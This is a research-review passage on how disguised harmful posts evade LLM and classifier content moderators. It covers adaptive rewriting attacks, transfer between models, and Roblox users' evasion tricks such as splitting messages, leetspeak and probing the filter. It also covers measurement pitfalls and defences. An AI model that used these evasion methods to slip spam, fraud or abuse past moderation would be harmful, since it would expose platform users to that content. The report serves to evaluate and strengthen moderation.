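The result after twelve rounds is for the one strategy finally chosen for the whole cluster, so a post that passed in an early round doesn't count if that strategy fails on it.

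### What twelve rounds achieved

The table shows results for seven leading models from early to mid-2026. The second column gives the miss rate on the original posts. The remaining columns give the readable attack success rate after twelve rounds, first overall and then by category.

| Moderator | Original posts | After 12 rounds | Abuse | Spam | Traffic diversion | Gambling and fraud | Pornography |
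|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 65.8% | 82.0% | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 79.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 72.4% | 81.6% | 71.2% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% | 86.0% | 81.9% | 92.1% | 93.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
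| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 91.6% | 87.2% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 91.7% |

Rewriting raised every model's rate by 36 to 46 points, mostly in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise. Jian and colleagues suggest that pornography and gambling leave more room for coded expressions. An insult may also lose its force when rewritten, while an advert still works if customers can find the contact details.

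The rates differ widely between categories. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the seven models on abuse but the weakest on gambling and fraud, where nearly every rewrite succeeded.

To test transfer, the researchers took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them unchanged to the other two models. The readable attack success rate was 72–77% on the model the evader had practised on and 49–55% on the others. The transfer ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, was 66–73%.

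That ratio overstates how well the rewrites transfer, because these models already missed 32–37% of the original posts. Transferred rewrites evaded detection 14 to 21 percentage points more often than the originals, compared with 36 to 41 points for rewrites tested on the model they were developed against. By this measure, between two-fifths and half of the gain carried over. A poster could still benefit from practising on a publicly available model instead of the platform's own.

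The researchers also tested whether ordinary training data would help. They trained three small open models further on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, and ran the twelve rounds again.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, mostly on pornography, where the attack success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. All three models were so vulnerable at the start that a moderate gain in skill might not show up after twelve rounds. Jian and colleagues don't report how these models did on unchanged posts, so the training may still have improved everyday moderation. The training also included no rewrites from the loop, and the experiments with crowdworkers and emoji suggest that training on posts that have already fooled the model works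 better.

### How far to trust the 80.3%

The 38.4% miss rate is for the original posts, all of which had already escaped one platform's moderation. A language model had selected them because they looked deliberately disguised. The comparison is therefore between a static test on disguised posts and an adaptive test. These seven models probably miss plain violations much less than 38.4% of the time.

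The 42-point average rise also combines several effects, since the evader rewrote the posts, had many tries and learned from feedback. Giving the same rewriting model twelve tries without feedback would show how much the learning contributed. Repeated tries can often succeed even without feedback. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent a chatbot unaltered requests up to 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 elaborate attacks on the same chatbot, although it used a different judge of success.

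Rewriting made a large difference in some of EvoHarmBench's clusters. In one cluster of posts steering readers to social-media accounts, the seven models caught every original, but 94.2% of the rewrites got past them. In a cluster promoting gambling sites, the models again caught every original, but 85.7% of the rewrites got past them. The disguises already in the originals can't explain these results, since the models caught all of those posts. Both clusters are among the ten most vulnerable of the 229, however, so they are not typical.

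The instructions to the moderators made evasion easier. They warned against over-blocking, told the models to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, and allowed vague invitations such as "message me" if the post gave no contact details. This is a sensible policy for a platform, and since it applied to both originals and rewrites, it can't explain the whole rise. But under it, an evader only has to make the evidence unclear, and passing the post may then be the correct decision. *FlexGuard* (2026) points out that moderation benchmarks generally test a single level of strictness. A stricter prompt would probably have lowered the 80.3% but produced more false positives.

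EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure how often models wrongly block them, as Jian and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.5 may have missed the fewest original posts because it recognised more disguises, or because it was quicker to block anything suspicious.

The automated evader also had advantages that posters lack. It could read the moderator's reasons, whereas a poster usually learns at most that a post was removed. It also received roughly 260 decisions on an average cluster (twelve rounds on 22 posts), and a poster who made that many attempts would put many accounts at risk. The outcome depended heavily on which model rewrote the posts.

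The loop also chose its strategies on the same posts that it used for the final score. Some strategies will have won partly because they happened to suit those posts, and they would probably do worse on new ones. This weakens the claim that the strategies are reusable, though it doesn't matter to an evader who only wants to get those particular posts through. The researchers could have tested reusability by developing each strategy on half of a cluster and scoring it on the other half.

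Readability is also uncertain, because the comparison model is given the original post, while readers on a platform have only the rewrite. The evader's starting instruction is to write text that people can easily connect to the original once they have seen it. The readers in Yang and colleagues' study had to find the harmful message without seeing the original, which is a better test of whether a disguise would work in practice.

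Jian and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound on attack success as people would judge it. Their own human check doesn't support this. Annotators read 272 rewrites that had passed the moderator and scored at least 0.5 for preserved meaning, and they agreed that 228 of them, or 83.8%, were still harmful. Applying that share to the average gives

$$80.3\% \times 0.838 \approx 67.3\%.$$

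The automatic score also missed harmful rewrites, which have to be added back to the success rate. Annotators read 166 rewrites that had passed the moderator but scored below 0.5, and judged 128 of them (77%) harmful. The paper doesn't give the total number of such rewrites, but they can't exceed the 19.7% that didn't count as successes. If all of those had passed the moderator, this would add 19.7% × 0.77 ≈ 15.2 points.

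The corrected rate is therefore between about 67% and 82.5%, and 80.3% is near the top of that range. 80.3% would be a lower bound only if the moderators had blocked fewer than 3% of all rewrites, which seems unlikely. The range is approximate because the checked rewrites came from all thirteen models in the study, including the small ones, and because the published table contains 272 high-scoring rewrites, although the researchers say they sampled 260.

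Errors by an automatic judge can also distort comparisons between moderators. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. EvoHarmBench's human check combined all the models, so gaps of a few points between moderators may come from the judge. The broader finding is safer. Even at 67%, rewriting would have nearly doubled the rate at which harmful posts got through.

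### What a sound test should report

A high success rate means little if the altered text no longer conveys the original message. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which tests misinformation classifiers, reports each attack's success rate, how well it preserved meaning and how many queries it needed. On one task, an attack called SCPN changed the classifier's answer for 94% of texts with 12 queries per text, but it scored 0.08 out of 1 for preserved meaning, and its combined score was zero. Another attack, BERT-ATTACK, changed 98% of answers and scored 0.66 for meaning, but needed 488 queries per text.

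The same principle applies to tests of moderators. The table lists the details that readers need in order to interpret an evasion rate.

| Detail to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and full policy prompt | An instruction to pass doubtful posts raises the miss rate |
| Miss rate on the same posts without the disguise | Some posts would have passed anyway |
| Number of tries, and which of them count | A 30% chance per try can become 66% after three |
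| Feedback after each try | Scores and written reasons reveal more than a removal does |
| Who or what wrote the disguises | A more capable or more willing rewriter finds more weaknesses |
| Share of passed posts that keep their meaning, and whether the judges saw the originals | Seeing the original makes a disguise easier to understand |
| The automatic judge's errors on each moderator | Different errors can create a false ranking |
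| Results on posts that played no part in developing the disguise | A strategy may fit only the posts used to develop it |
| False-positive rate on harmless posts, both plain and disguised | A moderator can stop every attack by blocking everything |

Evasion studies often leave out false positives, although these can be fairly easy to find. Goldzycher and colleagues ran their classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers, where hate speech should be rare. It flagged 8,056 of them. Annotators checked 3,227 of those, starting with the ones the classifier was most confident about, and fewer than 50 were hateful.

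## Why accuracy on clean data overstates accuracy in the field

A moderator's *field accuracy* is how often it is right on the posts a platform actually receives, and its *field recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts among them that it catches. Suppose a moderator catches 90% of plainly worded rule-breaking posts and 20% of disguised ones. Its recall on a test of plain posts would be 90%. Its field recall would be lower because platforms receive both kinds, and the gap would grow with the share of rule-breaking posts that are disguised.

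### Field recall as a weighted average

Let $q$ be the disguised share of all rule-breaking posts. The plain share is then $1-q$, and the moderator catches a different fraction of each:

$$R_{\text{field}} = (1-q)\,R_{\text{plain}} + q\,R_{\text{disguised}}.$$

The table uses the recalls of 0.90 and 0.20 from above. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Disguised share, $q$ | Field recall | Disguised posts as a share of all misses |
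|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 89% |

In the second row, 1,000 rule-breaking posts would include 800 plain ones and 200 disguised ones. The moderator would miss 80 of the plain posts and 160 of the disguised ones, so disguised posts would be a fifth of the violations but two-thirds of the misses. Even perfect recall on plain posts would raise field recall only to 0.84.

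The 0.20 is an average over many kinds of disguise. The gap between EvoHarmBench's fixed and adaptive tests suggests that the figure can fall as posters learn what works.

### Why better moderation increases the disguised share

When a moderator starts catching more plain posts, some of their authors give up and others try a disguise. Both responses raise $q$.

In another invented example, a platform receives 900 plain and 100 disguised rule-breaking posts a month. Its moderator catches 70% of the plain ones and 20% of the disguised ones, so field recall is 65%. The platform then upgrades to a model that catches 90% of plain posts but still catches only 20% of disguised ones. If posters behaved as before, field recall would rise to 83%. But suppose they stop submitting 600 of the plain posts and disguise another 100. That leaves 200 of each kind, and field recall falls to 55%.

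The upgrade still cut the number of rule-breaking posts that got through from 350 to 180. Field recall is therefore a poor measure of how much harm remains on a platform.

### What happens to precision

Missed posts also make a moderator's flags less reliable. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, 1% of them break the rules, and the moderator wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Recall 0.90 | Recall 0.55 |
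|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts flagged | 900 | 550 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 31% | 22% |
| Rule-breaking posts passed | 100 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 97.6% |

Precision falls even though the moderator makes no more mistakes on acceptable posts. Reviewers find a violation in about one in five flagged posts, instead of one in three.

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when a moderator misses more than four times as many harmful posts. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a ten-word keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

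### Test sets built from past removals

The posts a platform has already removed are a convenient source of rule-breaking examples for testing a new moderator. They include only posts the old moderator caught, so successful evasions are missing.

With $q$ at 0.2 and the same recalls as before, the old moderator removes 720 plain posts and 40 disguised ones out of every 1,000 violations. Disguised posts then make up 5% of the test set, compared with 20% of all violations. A new moderator with the same two recalls would score about 86% on this set, although its field recall is 76%. The real score would probably be higher, because the 40 disguised posts are the ones that failed to fool the old moderator.

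The labels on the acceptable half of the test set can also be wrong. If the platform labels every post it left up as acceptable, that half includes the evasions that succeeded. When a new moderator correctly flags one of them, the test counts a false positive, so catching evasions the platform missed lowers the moderator's measured accuracy.

A collection of user-reported misses has the opposite bias, because it leaves out everything the old moderator caught.

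### How Roblox users responded to being blocked

Roblox is a gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children. Its software checks chat messages before other players see them and replaces blocked text with # characters, so users can immediately see what was blocked. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) studied how users responded.

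Researchers recorded the chat windows of public servers for four popular games in 2024 and 2025. Text-recognition software turned the video into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, and 4% to 5% of the messages contained masked text. To study evasion, the researchers selected users with at least seven masked messages and read their chat histories until further users revealed no new techniques. They read 12,612 messages from 94 users.

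The study found six evasion techniques. The most common was splitting a message over several lines. Users also restated blocked information in another form, altered spellings, used abbreviations or code words, and swapped letters for digits or symbols. The sixth was probing, in which a user tried successive variants to learn what the filter would allow. After the filter masked one user's mention of an outside chat app, the user tried an abbreviation, commented on the filter, and then described the name piece by piece.

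Splitting, where a poster spreads a prohibited message across several posts, is hard to include in an ordinary test because the test gives the moderator one complete post at a time. Each post may be harmless on its own, so a moderator can judge every post correctly and still let the prohibited message through. Measuring recall per post would miss this failure.

The chat histories support the idea that blocking leads to disguise, since some users reworded a message within a line or two of seeing it masked. But they can't show how often this happens, because the 94 users had all been caught repeatedly, and someone whose disguises worked from the start would never have entered the sample. The study therefore gives no estimate of $q$ or of the share of disguises that succeed.

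Some of the apparent evasion may also be transcription error. The software often read a row of # characters as "H" or "4", and one of the paper's examples of leetspeak is "CHAT5", a word that posters probably had no reason to disguise.

The study provides better evidence about unsafe chat in general than about evasion. The researchers divided the messages into blocks of 50, and two annotators labelled 2,000 blocks chosen at random. Of the 1,967 blocks in English, 287 (15%) were unsafe. This is a reasonable estimate for those public servers, but it doesn't separate disguised messages from plain ones, and "unsafe" covers anything from swearing to grooming.

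Kaushik and colleagues then used the language model gpt-oss-120b to screen the rest. They call the resulting count a lower bound because the model had missed 29% of the unsafe blocks in the labelled sample. However, fewer than a third of the blocks it flagged in that sample were unsafe, so its errors could also make the count too high. To reduce this problem, they kept only the flags that the model marked as certain, and they confirmed 322 of the 440 they reviewed.

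### Sampling the posts that passed

To measure field recall, a platform has to look for violations among the posts its moderator passed. In the method Wei and colleagues describe, the platform first checks a sample of flagged posts to estimate how many flags were correct. It then has people label a random sample of passed posts and scales up the share that break the rules to estimate how many violations the moderator missed. In the example with 100,000 posts and a recall of 0.55, the platform would find that 22% of 2,530 flagged posts and 0.46% of 97,470 passed posts broke the rules, which gives about 550 catches and 450 misses.

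The difficulty is that misses are rare. If a share $p$ of passed posts break the rules, estimating $p$ to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \frac{1-p}{p}$$

labels. For 0.46% this is about 20,700 posts, and for 0.1% it is about 96,000.

Platforms can label fewer posts by using a classifier to choose which ones to label. Wei and colleagues sorted passed comments into groups by toxicity score, labelled more from the groups where the answer was least certain, and weighted the results to represent all the comments. The best version needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling.

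*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that Pinterest uses every day. Pinterest is more likely to sample posts with many views and high risk scores, and it corrects for this when it estimates how common violations are. For three policy areas, using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

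These methods rarely select well-disguised posts, because those posts have low risk scores. The estimate is still correct on average, since every post has some chance of selection and posts less likely to be selected get more weight, but it becomes noisier. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less informative in a simulation, the average estimate barely changed, while the margin of error grew by up to 63%. Successful evasion should have a similar effect.

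Random sampling can't correct for labellers who don't recognise a violation. Their errors distort the estimated violation rate, just as an automatic judge's errors distort an attack success rate. When violations are rare, false positives matter most. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will nearly double the estimate.

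Evasion makes low recall a more serious problem because the labeller and the moderator may miss the same posts. Pinterest's labeller is a language model. Suppose a similar labeller examined all the posts the moderator passed in the example, where the 450 misses consist of 50 plain posts and 400 disguised ones. If it recognised every plain post but only a tenth of the disguised ones, it would find 90 misses. The platform would estimate the moderator's recall at 86%, when it is really 55%. Pinterest has people check a random part of the sample, but this helps only if they can recognise the disguised posts.

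The standard set by human labels can also shift. On Instagram, the measured share of views of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. If such changes can raise an estimate by about half, reviewers learning a new code word could plausibly have a similar effect.

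Both companies measure *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, rather than the share of posts that break the rules. As Facebook (2019) explains, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. This suits a company that wants to know what people see, but a coded post that circulates in a small group will hardly affect the figure.

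### User reports and reviewed removals

User reports take less work for the platform, because readers do the searching. If reviewers confirm 60 reports of posts that the moderator passed, the platform knows that it missed at least 60. In the running example, 550 catches and 60 known misses give an estimated recall of 90%. This is only an upper limit, because most of the 450 misses went unreported.

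Unreported posts are unlikely to resemble reported ones. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Internal Facebook records from 2020, described by Daily Maverick, show the same problem with hate speech. Repeat offenders often joined groups of like-minded people, who rarely reported them. Coded language is most useful in such groups, so reports probably miss more disguised posts than plain ones.

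Reviewing a sample of removals measures precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts its enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. A platform could achieve any of these figures while missing nearly every disguised post, because the sample excludes posts that evade removal.

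Removal totals are no more informative about evasion. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy discusses a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled. More violations, better detection or wrongful removals could each have caused the rise. By the same reasoning, a fall in removals could mean that posters have stopped breaking the rules or have learned to hide it. Successful appeals reveal some wrongful removals but not missed violations, because nobody appeals against a post being left up.

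### What platforms have published

The lowest well-known estimates come from Facebook documents leaked in 2021. According to The Next Web (2021), the company acted on an estimated 3–5% of hate speech and 0.6% of violence and incitement. Facebook responded that AI removed more than 97% of the content it deemed hateful or dangerous (Fox Business, *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%*). Both figures could be true if, for example, the company removed 40 of 1,000 hateful posts and software found 39 of the 40. Its recall would then be 4%, while AI would account for 97.5% of removals.

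The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

The last column of the table is derived from the other three. If $A$ is accuracy, $P$ precision and $R$ recall, the share of rule-breaking posts in the test set must be

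$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\,(1-P)/P}.$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
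| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |

Facebook misses almost half of the violations, yet its accuracy rounds to 100%. YouTube's recall figure would mean that its software caught about one violation in 670, which is so low that the company may have defined recall differently.

The four platforms with the highest recall have the least plausible test sets. Snapchat's precision and recall together imply an accuracy of at least 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reports, so the three figures can't all describe the same set of posts. The figures from Pinterest, TikTok and X imply that most of the posts tested broke the rules, which can't be true of ordinary traffic. Platforms may have averaged their figures over languages or types of content, so these implied shares of rule-breaking posts are rough.

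A high share of violations in a test set doesn't by itself distort recall, which depends only on the rule-breaking posts, but the way those posts were found can. If they came from earlier flags and reports, as seems likely, the test sets leave out most successful evasions. The lower recall that Facebook and Instagram reported may therefore reflect a more realistic test rather than worse moderation.

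None of these figures separates disguised posts from plain ones. A platform that already labels random samples could separate them with little extra work by asking labellers to mark whether each violation was disguised. Together with the moderator's original decisions, those marks would give estimates of $q$ and both recalls, at least for disguises the labellers recognise.

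## Defences and their costs

Most defences against disguised posts change either the text the moderator receives or the moderator itself. Others limit what a poster can learn by trying again. All of them have drawbacks, usually false positives, delay or added computing time, and studies tend to measure these less carefully than the benefits.

### Converting odd characters before screening

*Text normalisation* replaces unusual characters with standard ones before the moderator reads a post. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which is about detecting AI-written text, describes a typical sequence:

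1. Replace Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and stylised letters with the Latin letters they resemble, using a prepared table.
2. Replace curly quotation marks, long dashes and fractions with plain versions.
3. Separate accents from their letters and delete the accents.
4. Delete invisible formatting characters.
5. Reduce runs of spaces to a single space.

The first step needs a table because Unicode assigns different numbers to a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a", and the standard conversions don't change one into the other. The whole sequence takes negligible time. It replaces look-alike letters and removes invisible characters, but it doesn't change homophones or code words.

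In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, normalising text during screening was an effective defence, but normalising the training data was harmful because it erased the disguised examples that the detector would have learned from. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) had already applied the idea of normalising during screening to moderation. It put a text filter in front of Perspective and compared Perspective's scores with and without the filter.

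The drawback is that some conversions are ambiguous. In one Roblox message that Kaushik and Hasan quote, "b4" stands for an insult, but in most chats it means "before". Deleting accents turns the French words for "sinner" (*pécheur*) and "fisherman" (*pêcheur*) into the same string. Chinese has more of these ambiguities. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark of disguised Chinese, "da ren" is the pinyin for both "to beat someone" and "grown-up".

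*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxic posts about otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women), reports that nearly 40% of the toxic phrases it found on Weibo were disguised. It suggests converting each post to pinyin and looking for matches with known vulgar terms. This would catch homophones, the disguise that language models handled worst in the Chinese benchmark, but it would also match innocent words that sound the same. The study predicts that the conversion would reduce missed posts but does not measure the reduction.

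A platform can limit errors caused by the conversion by giving the moderator both the original and the converted text and letting it choose the reading that fits the sentence. This roughly doubles the amount of text the moderator has to process.

### Training on disguised examples

Training a classifier on a disguise usually enables it to detect that disguise afterwards. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that retraining an abuse classifier on altered posts it had misclassified cut its error rate from 71.3% to zero on posts that used visually similar characters, and from 76.2% to 5.9% on posts that switched language. This retraining requires access to the model, so a platform that rents a moderation service can't do it.

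The gain from training a classifier on one disguise rarely carries over to others. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, altered English comments in nine ways, such as repeating letters, masking them with asterisks and replacing phrases with abbreviations. A BERT classifier trained on one kind of alteration did well on that kind but badly on most of the others, often no better than guessing.

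A platform has to keep retraining its classifier as new disguises appear, and a classifier that learns the newest one may forget the older ones. When Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on nine disguises one after another, its average accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 85.9% when they trained on all nine together. Their system, ContiGuard, also learns the disguises in sequence but includes a few old examples in each round of training. It reached 86.5%.

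Perspective scored 64.7% on the same comments, but it had not trained on these disguises, so the fairer comparison is with the 85.9%. ContiGuard scored about half a percentage point higher than retraining on all the old and new examples together. Retraining is quick at this scale, and with a fifth of the data ContiGuard needed about nine minutes of training per disguise. It did better on disguised comments written by real people when it trained on 20–60% of the artificial examples instead of all of them, probably because the artificial disguises were more extreme than the real ones.

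Software can produce disguised examples in bulk, but many are useless. *TaeBench* (2025) collected 940,000 altered texts from more than twenty attack methods and kept 264,000 that fooled a classifier, read naturally and were still toxic. Training on the filtered set made two toxicity detectors significantly more robust.

PROF, a Python package from *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022), might be a simpler source of examples. It masks letters in swear words and can restore them, and is meant for researchers who quote offensive text in their papers. A platform could use it to generate masked training examples or to unmask posts before screening, but it handles only this one disguise, and its developers did not test it for either purpose.

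### Over-flagging after training

The Chinese benchmark provides the clearest measure of the drawbacks such training can have. Yang and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's detection by either putting ten explained examples of a disguise in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on 10, 20 or 40 examples. The table shows how many disguised toxic sentences the model then detected and how many harmless sentences it flagged.

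| GPT-4o-mini | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules, all with split characters. Compared with the unchanged model, the model fine-tuned on ten examples would catch about 390 more violations and wrongly flag about 27,600 more harmless posts. With examples in the prompt instead, the model would catch about 280 more violations and wrongly flag about 1,270 more harmless posts. The platform would also pay for the longer prompt on every post.

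Native speakers then checked whether the model had correctly interpreted the disguises it caught. With examples in the prompt, it had misread 73% of the split characters, 60% of the pinyin initials and 30% of the emoji. In one case it correctly flagged an insult but read a split character as "dog" when the character meant "monkey". The model had apparently learned to treat odd-looking text as suspicious, which works in a test only if the harmless posts look normal. The fine-tuned model flagged a harmless post that used emoji to express admiration for someone who runs five kilometres a day.

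Forty examples are very few, and the researchers warn that larger training sets might give different results. The results are more encouraging in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, where models trained on both plain and disguised text generally had higher F1 scores than models trained on either alone. Including disguised *neutral* sentences, as the Korean dataset does, seems the most obvious precaution when training a moderator on disguised text.

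Training on layout disguises is less well understood. In their layout study, Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning can help BERT-type classifiers, but that the effects of warnings and examples in a prompt depend heavily on wording and don't generalise well. They recommend building the transformation rules into the model itself, which existing moderation services don't allow customers to do.

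### Switching off vulnerable attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried to repair classifiers without retraining them. Models like BERT contain *attention heads*, small components that determine how much each token draws on the others. The researchers switched off each of the 144 heads in their version of BERT, one at a time, to find which ones made the classifier more likely to misclassify altered text. They then disabled the worst two.

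The attack had full access to the classifier's internal calculations and replaced words with near-equivalents, reducing accuracy on the texts it altered to almost zero. The table shows how much of RoBERTa's accuracy was restored by this repair and by two kinds of retraining. People wrote the Jigsaw comments, while a language model generated the ToxiGen statements.

| RoBERTa | Jigsaw, unaltered | Jigsaw, altered | ToxiGen, unaltered | ToxiGen, altered |
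|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 0% | 86.2% | 0% |
| Two heads switched off | 93.9% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 29.8% |
| Training with small shifts in word values | 94.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 38.7% |
| Training with altered texts added | 83.6% | 59.1% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

On Jigsaw, switching off two heads looks like an excellent bargain, with a gain of 73 points for a loss of 0.6. But only 7.9% of the unaltered comments in that test were toxic, so the overall accuracy says little about them. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the toxic share, the loss in accuracy grew from 1.67 points at 10% toxic to 36.88 points at 90%. If the repair costs $a$ points of accuracy on toxic comments and adds $b$ points on harmless ones, then

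$$0.1a - 0.9b = 1.67, \qquad 0.9a - 0.1b = 36.88,$$

which gives $a \approx 41$ and $b \approx 2.7$. The repaired classifier's recall on plain toxic comments is therefore about 41 percentage points lower. A platform would hardly accept that.

The 73 points also mostly reflect harmless comments that the attack made the classifier flag, rather than toxic comments that evaded it. The attack on Jigsaw started from 7,400 comments, of which 583 were toxic, and it fooled RoBERTa on 2,415, so at least three-quarters of those 2,415 must have been harmless. The repair disables the heads that detect toxicity, which clears harmless comments. On ToxiGen, where about half of the attacked texts were toxic, the repair did worst of the three defences.

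Adding altered texts to the training data worked best on ToxiGen and barely reduced ordinary accuracy there, but it lowered ordinary accuracy on Jigsaw by 11 points. Training with shifted word values was unstable on Jigsaw, where one more pass through the data reduced accuracy on altered comments from 69.0% to 12.4%.

The researchers also disabled one of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama Guard 2, a guard model, and recovered 37.3 points on altered ToxiGen texts. The paper's abstract reports an accompanying loss of 0.6 points or less, but its limitations section says this loss has not yet been measured for Llama Guard 2.

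### Stating the plain meaning first

Another approach is to have a language model interpret a post before it is judged. For "you absolute 1d10t", it might write "the writer calls the reader an idiot". In ContiGuard, a language model explains how it would look for a hidden meaning, why it would look that way, and what it found. A BERT classifier then uses this explanation alongside the original post. Removing the explanations lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 82.0%.

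Achieving that 4.5-point gain slows moderation, because every post needs a call to a language model. The version that skips this call during screening handles about 220 posts a second. Kang and colleagues report overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from catching toxic posts and how much from clearing harmless ones.

The model's written interpretation helps most when a post disguises a word that the model can recover. It should help less when the wording is plain and the hostility lies in an unstated conclusion that the model has to infer. It does at least let a reviewer see that the model misread a word, which a bare "unsafe" label does not.

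### Keeping a glossary current

A glossary defends against coded words, which normalisation can't undo. The otome study suggests updating it weekly. Software would extract new words that have become common in relevant forums, a language model would judge from context whether each is toxic, and people would check the candidates before adding them.

Slang and memes made up 26% of the toxic phrases in the study's Weibo data, so a perfect glossary would address about a quarter of those phrases. The study doesn't measure how many slang terms and memes the weekly process would find. The process would presumably do best with words that are new in form, since an old word with a new meaning, such as "panoramic", may hardly change in total frequency.

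The weekly schedule also lets posters use each new code word for at least a few days. More frequent updates would shorten this period but give the human checkers more work. A definition doesn't show why a poster used a word, so entries with harmless example sentences would probably cause fewer false positives than a bare list of suspicious words.

### Combining unlike moderators

If a platform removes a post when either of two moderation models flags it, a disguised post has to get past both. In the transfer test by Jian and colleagues, adding a second model would have cut the success rate of rewrites aimed at the first from over 70% to 55% at most. The evader could respond by testing rewrites against both models.

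If two models each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable posts, and a flag from either is enough, together they wrongly flag between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Requiring both to flag a post would reduce false positives but make evasion easier. Running a second model also roughly doubles the cost, unless it checks only some of the posts.

The second moderator also has to cover the same rules. Furniturewala and Zubiaga gave Llama Guard 2 the altered Jigsaw comments that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa, and only 1.8–3.1% of them turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. But Llama Guard 2 had few correct verdicts to overturn, since it caught only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments when they were unaltered. Its safety categories don't cover ordinary rudeness. On ToxiGen, which matches its hate category better, 31–42% of the altered toxic texts changed its verdict.

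Moderators that receive the same input can also have the same weakness. All thirteen moderators in the layout study did badly on highlighted words scattered through a review, so a committee of them would have done badly too. Including a moderator that sees an image of the post adds different information, although images also have weaknesses.

### Models built for evasive content

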